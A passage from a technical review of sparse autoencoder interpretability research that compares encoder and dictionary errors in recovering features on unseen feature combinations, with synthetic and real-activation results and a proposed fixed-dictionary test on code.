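The theorem concerns exact recovery of every possible combination. It doesn't give the average error, so an encoder could still be nearly right on most inputs. The theorem also doesn't apply to encoders with several layers, but extra layers don't necessarily help with new combinations. When Barin Pacela and colleagues added a layer of 256 units to the encoder in their three-feature example, it became almost perfect on the training combinations but still assigned every example of the new combination to features that had occurred together in training.

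### Held-out combinations in synthetic data

The main experiments use synthetic data with 50 to 10,000 features. Each example has $k$ active features with random strengths between 0 and 1, and a random matrix maps them to a vector with fewer dimensions than there are features. With 100 features and 10 active, the vector has 47 dimensions, which is roughly the number at which theory predicts that a search using the true directions will succeed.

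In training, feature 1 occurs only with features from the first half of the list, while in the test it occurs only with features from the second half. Training examples without feature 1 can include any of the other features, so only the combinations in the test are new.

The main score is the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which pairs each true feature with one latent and averages the correlations between their activations. A score of 1 means perfect recovery up to scale. The SAEs used ReLU, JumpReLU, TopK or matching pursuit. The table gives approximate scores from tests with 10 active features and 5,000 training examples.

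| Dictionary | How activations are found | MCC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True directions | FISTA | at least 0.95 |
| Learned by alternating FISTA with dictionary updates | FISTA | 0.75–0.95, but 0.3 with 10,000 features |
| SAE's | SAE's encoder | 0.15–0.4 |
| SAE's, held fixed | FISTA | 0.15–0.4 |

With the true directions, a simple classifier on the activations also determined whether feature 1 was above 0.5 in about 97% of the new combinations, so the problem is solvable. Replacing only the SAE's encoder made little difference, and Barin Pacela and colleagues conclude that the dictionary is the main limit. The learned directions had the right lengths, but many pointed the wrong way.

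The encoders also activated the wrong latents. When 10 of 5,000 features were active, the ReLU encoder activated about 120 latents, of which roughly one was correct. Refitting the strengths of the activated latents made recovery worse.

### How firm the verdict on the dictionary is

The encoder matters more in some tests than the table suggests, because FISTA's result depends on the penalty $\lambda$. With 5,000 features and a better penalty, FISTA raised MCC from about 0.25 to 0.4 for some SAEs, compared with 0.95 with the true directions. The encoder would then account for about a fifth of the gap and the dictionary for the rest.

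TopK is a larger exception. With 100 features, its directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.93 to the true ones, and FISTA on this dictionary reached an MCC of about 0.87 on the new combinations. In a separate test of the same size, the TopK encoder levelled off at 0.35–0.45, even on familiar combinations, so the encoder seems to be the main problem here. The paper's text describes this advantage as vanishing for larger TopK dictionaries, but a figure caption puts the similarity above 0.9 at every size.

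The decline with more features may partly reflect a lack of data. With 5,000 training examples and 10 of 10,000 features active in each, a feature occurs only about five times. Using up to 100,000 examples barely helped most SAEs, but the researchers tested this only with 100 features.

The SAEs also recovered features poorly on familiar combinations, so new combinations aren't the only cause of their low scores. The method that learns its dictionary with FISTA scored about the same on familiar and new combinations, even where its dictionary was poor. This suggests that the dictionary largely determines how well features are recovered overall, while the one-pass encoder causes much of the further drop on new combinations.

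Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, ran the fixed-dictionary test with far more data: a million examples, each with about 60 active features. They tested no change of distribution, but they report reconstruction as well as recovery. For TopK SAEs, with 60 latents active in both cases:

| True features | Similarity of dictionary to true directions | FVU, encoder | FVU, search | Error removed |
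| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3,072 | 0.98 | 0.188 | 0.080 | 57% |
| 6,144 | 0.81 | 0.354 | 0.301 | 15% |
| 9,216 | 0.23 | 0.597 | 0.573 | 4% |
| 12,288 | 0.18 | 0.600 | 0.577 | 4% |

A search removes over half the error when the dictionary is almost right, but hardly any when it is mostly wrong. The encoder's and dictionary's faults may also be connected, because the encoder's activations determine how training updates the dictionary. When Choi and colleagues replaced the encoder with a search throughout training, they recovered almost all the true directions at every size. Their method also refits the activations and penalises similar directions, so the search may not be the only reason for this result.

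### Real activations

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so researchers can't compute MCC against them. They can still hold the dictionary fixed and measure reconstruction. Engels and colleagues did this with gradient pursuit on Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 9B, using text from the Pile. At equal L0, gradient pursuit lowered total FVU by only 3–5%, and the part of the error that a linear map can't predict hardly changed.

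This reduction in error is close to what Choi and colleagues found with a mostly wrong dictionary. The similarity doesn't prove that Gemma Scope's directions are wrong, because the synthetic vectors have an exact sparse solution, whereas real activations may contain a dense component that no small set of latents can reproduce. But the result does suggest that a better encoder alone would remove little of the error on ordinary text.

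Other experiments on real activations change the dictionary along with the encoder. O'Neill and colleagues trained SAEs on GPT-2 with OpenWebText and found that an encoder with a hidden layer reduced the normalised error from 0.061 to 0.055, with slightly fewer active latents. Barin Pacela and colleagues trained classifiers on Gemma 2 2B activations for eight text datasets. Average accuracy was 95.8% with a dictionary learned by FISTA, 94.6% with a TopK SAE and 95.6% with the full activation vector. On the code dataset, the FISTA dictionary beat the SAE by only 0.4 points. None of these tests withheld combinations of features, and the researchers know of no public benchmark that does this for natural text.

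The gap could be larger in language models than in tests with random synthetic directions, because real features are often related. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) finds that one-pass SAEs tend to learn dictionaries whose directions are nearly perpendicular, and that matching pursuit handles strongly correlated features better.

### The fixed-dictionary test on code

The same test could show why a web-trained SAE reconstructs code badly. Researchers would need samples of web text and code, and three measurements of FVU on each:

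1. Run the SAE as usual and record how many latents are active at each token.
2. Keep those latents but refit their strengths, to find out how much error comes from wrong strengths alone.
3. Ignore the encoder and run gradient pursuit on the same dictionary, stopping at the same number of latents for each token.

Write $E$ for FVU with the encoder and $S$ for FVU with the search. The rise in error from web text to code then splits into two parts:

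$$E_{\text{code}}-E_{\text{web}}=\underbrace{(E_{\text{code}}-S_{\text{code}})-(E_{\text{web}}-S_{\text{web}})}_{\text{encoder}}+\underbrace{(S_{\text{code}}-S_{\text{web}})}_{\text{dictionary or harder text}}$$

In the earlier invented example, FVU rose from 0.20 on web text to 0.25 on code. If the search lowered these values to 0.19 and 0.22, the encoder would account for 0.02 of the rise. The other 0.03 would come from missing directions or from code being harder to reconstruct. Training a second SAE on code would help separate those two causes.

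The split between encoder error and dictionary error is approximate. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), which uses the same replacement, treats gradient pursuit as a practical upper limit on what an encoder could achieve. But gradient pursuit doesn't always find the best code, so some of the encoder's error could be counted as the dictionary's.

A lower error also doesn't guarantee that the search found the right latents. In the synthetic test with 9,216 features, the search reduced FVU by 4%, but MCC stayed at 0.048. On code, researchers should check whether the latents the search adds fit the text.

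No published study seems to have run this test on code. The closest evidence for a FineWeb-Edu SAE is the chemistry experiment by Koriagin and colleagues, in which a small second SAE explained about a third of the variance that the first had left unexplained. This suggests that the first SAE's dictionary lacked some directions, but the second SAE also has its own encoder, which may have corrected some of the first encoder's mistakes. Running gradient pursuit with the original dictionary on the same chemistry text would show how much of the improvement was possible without new latents.
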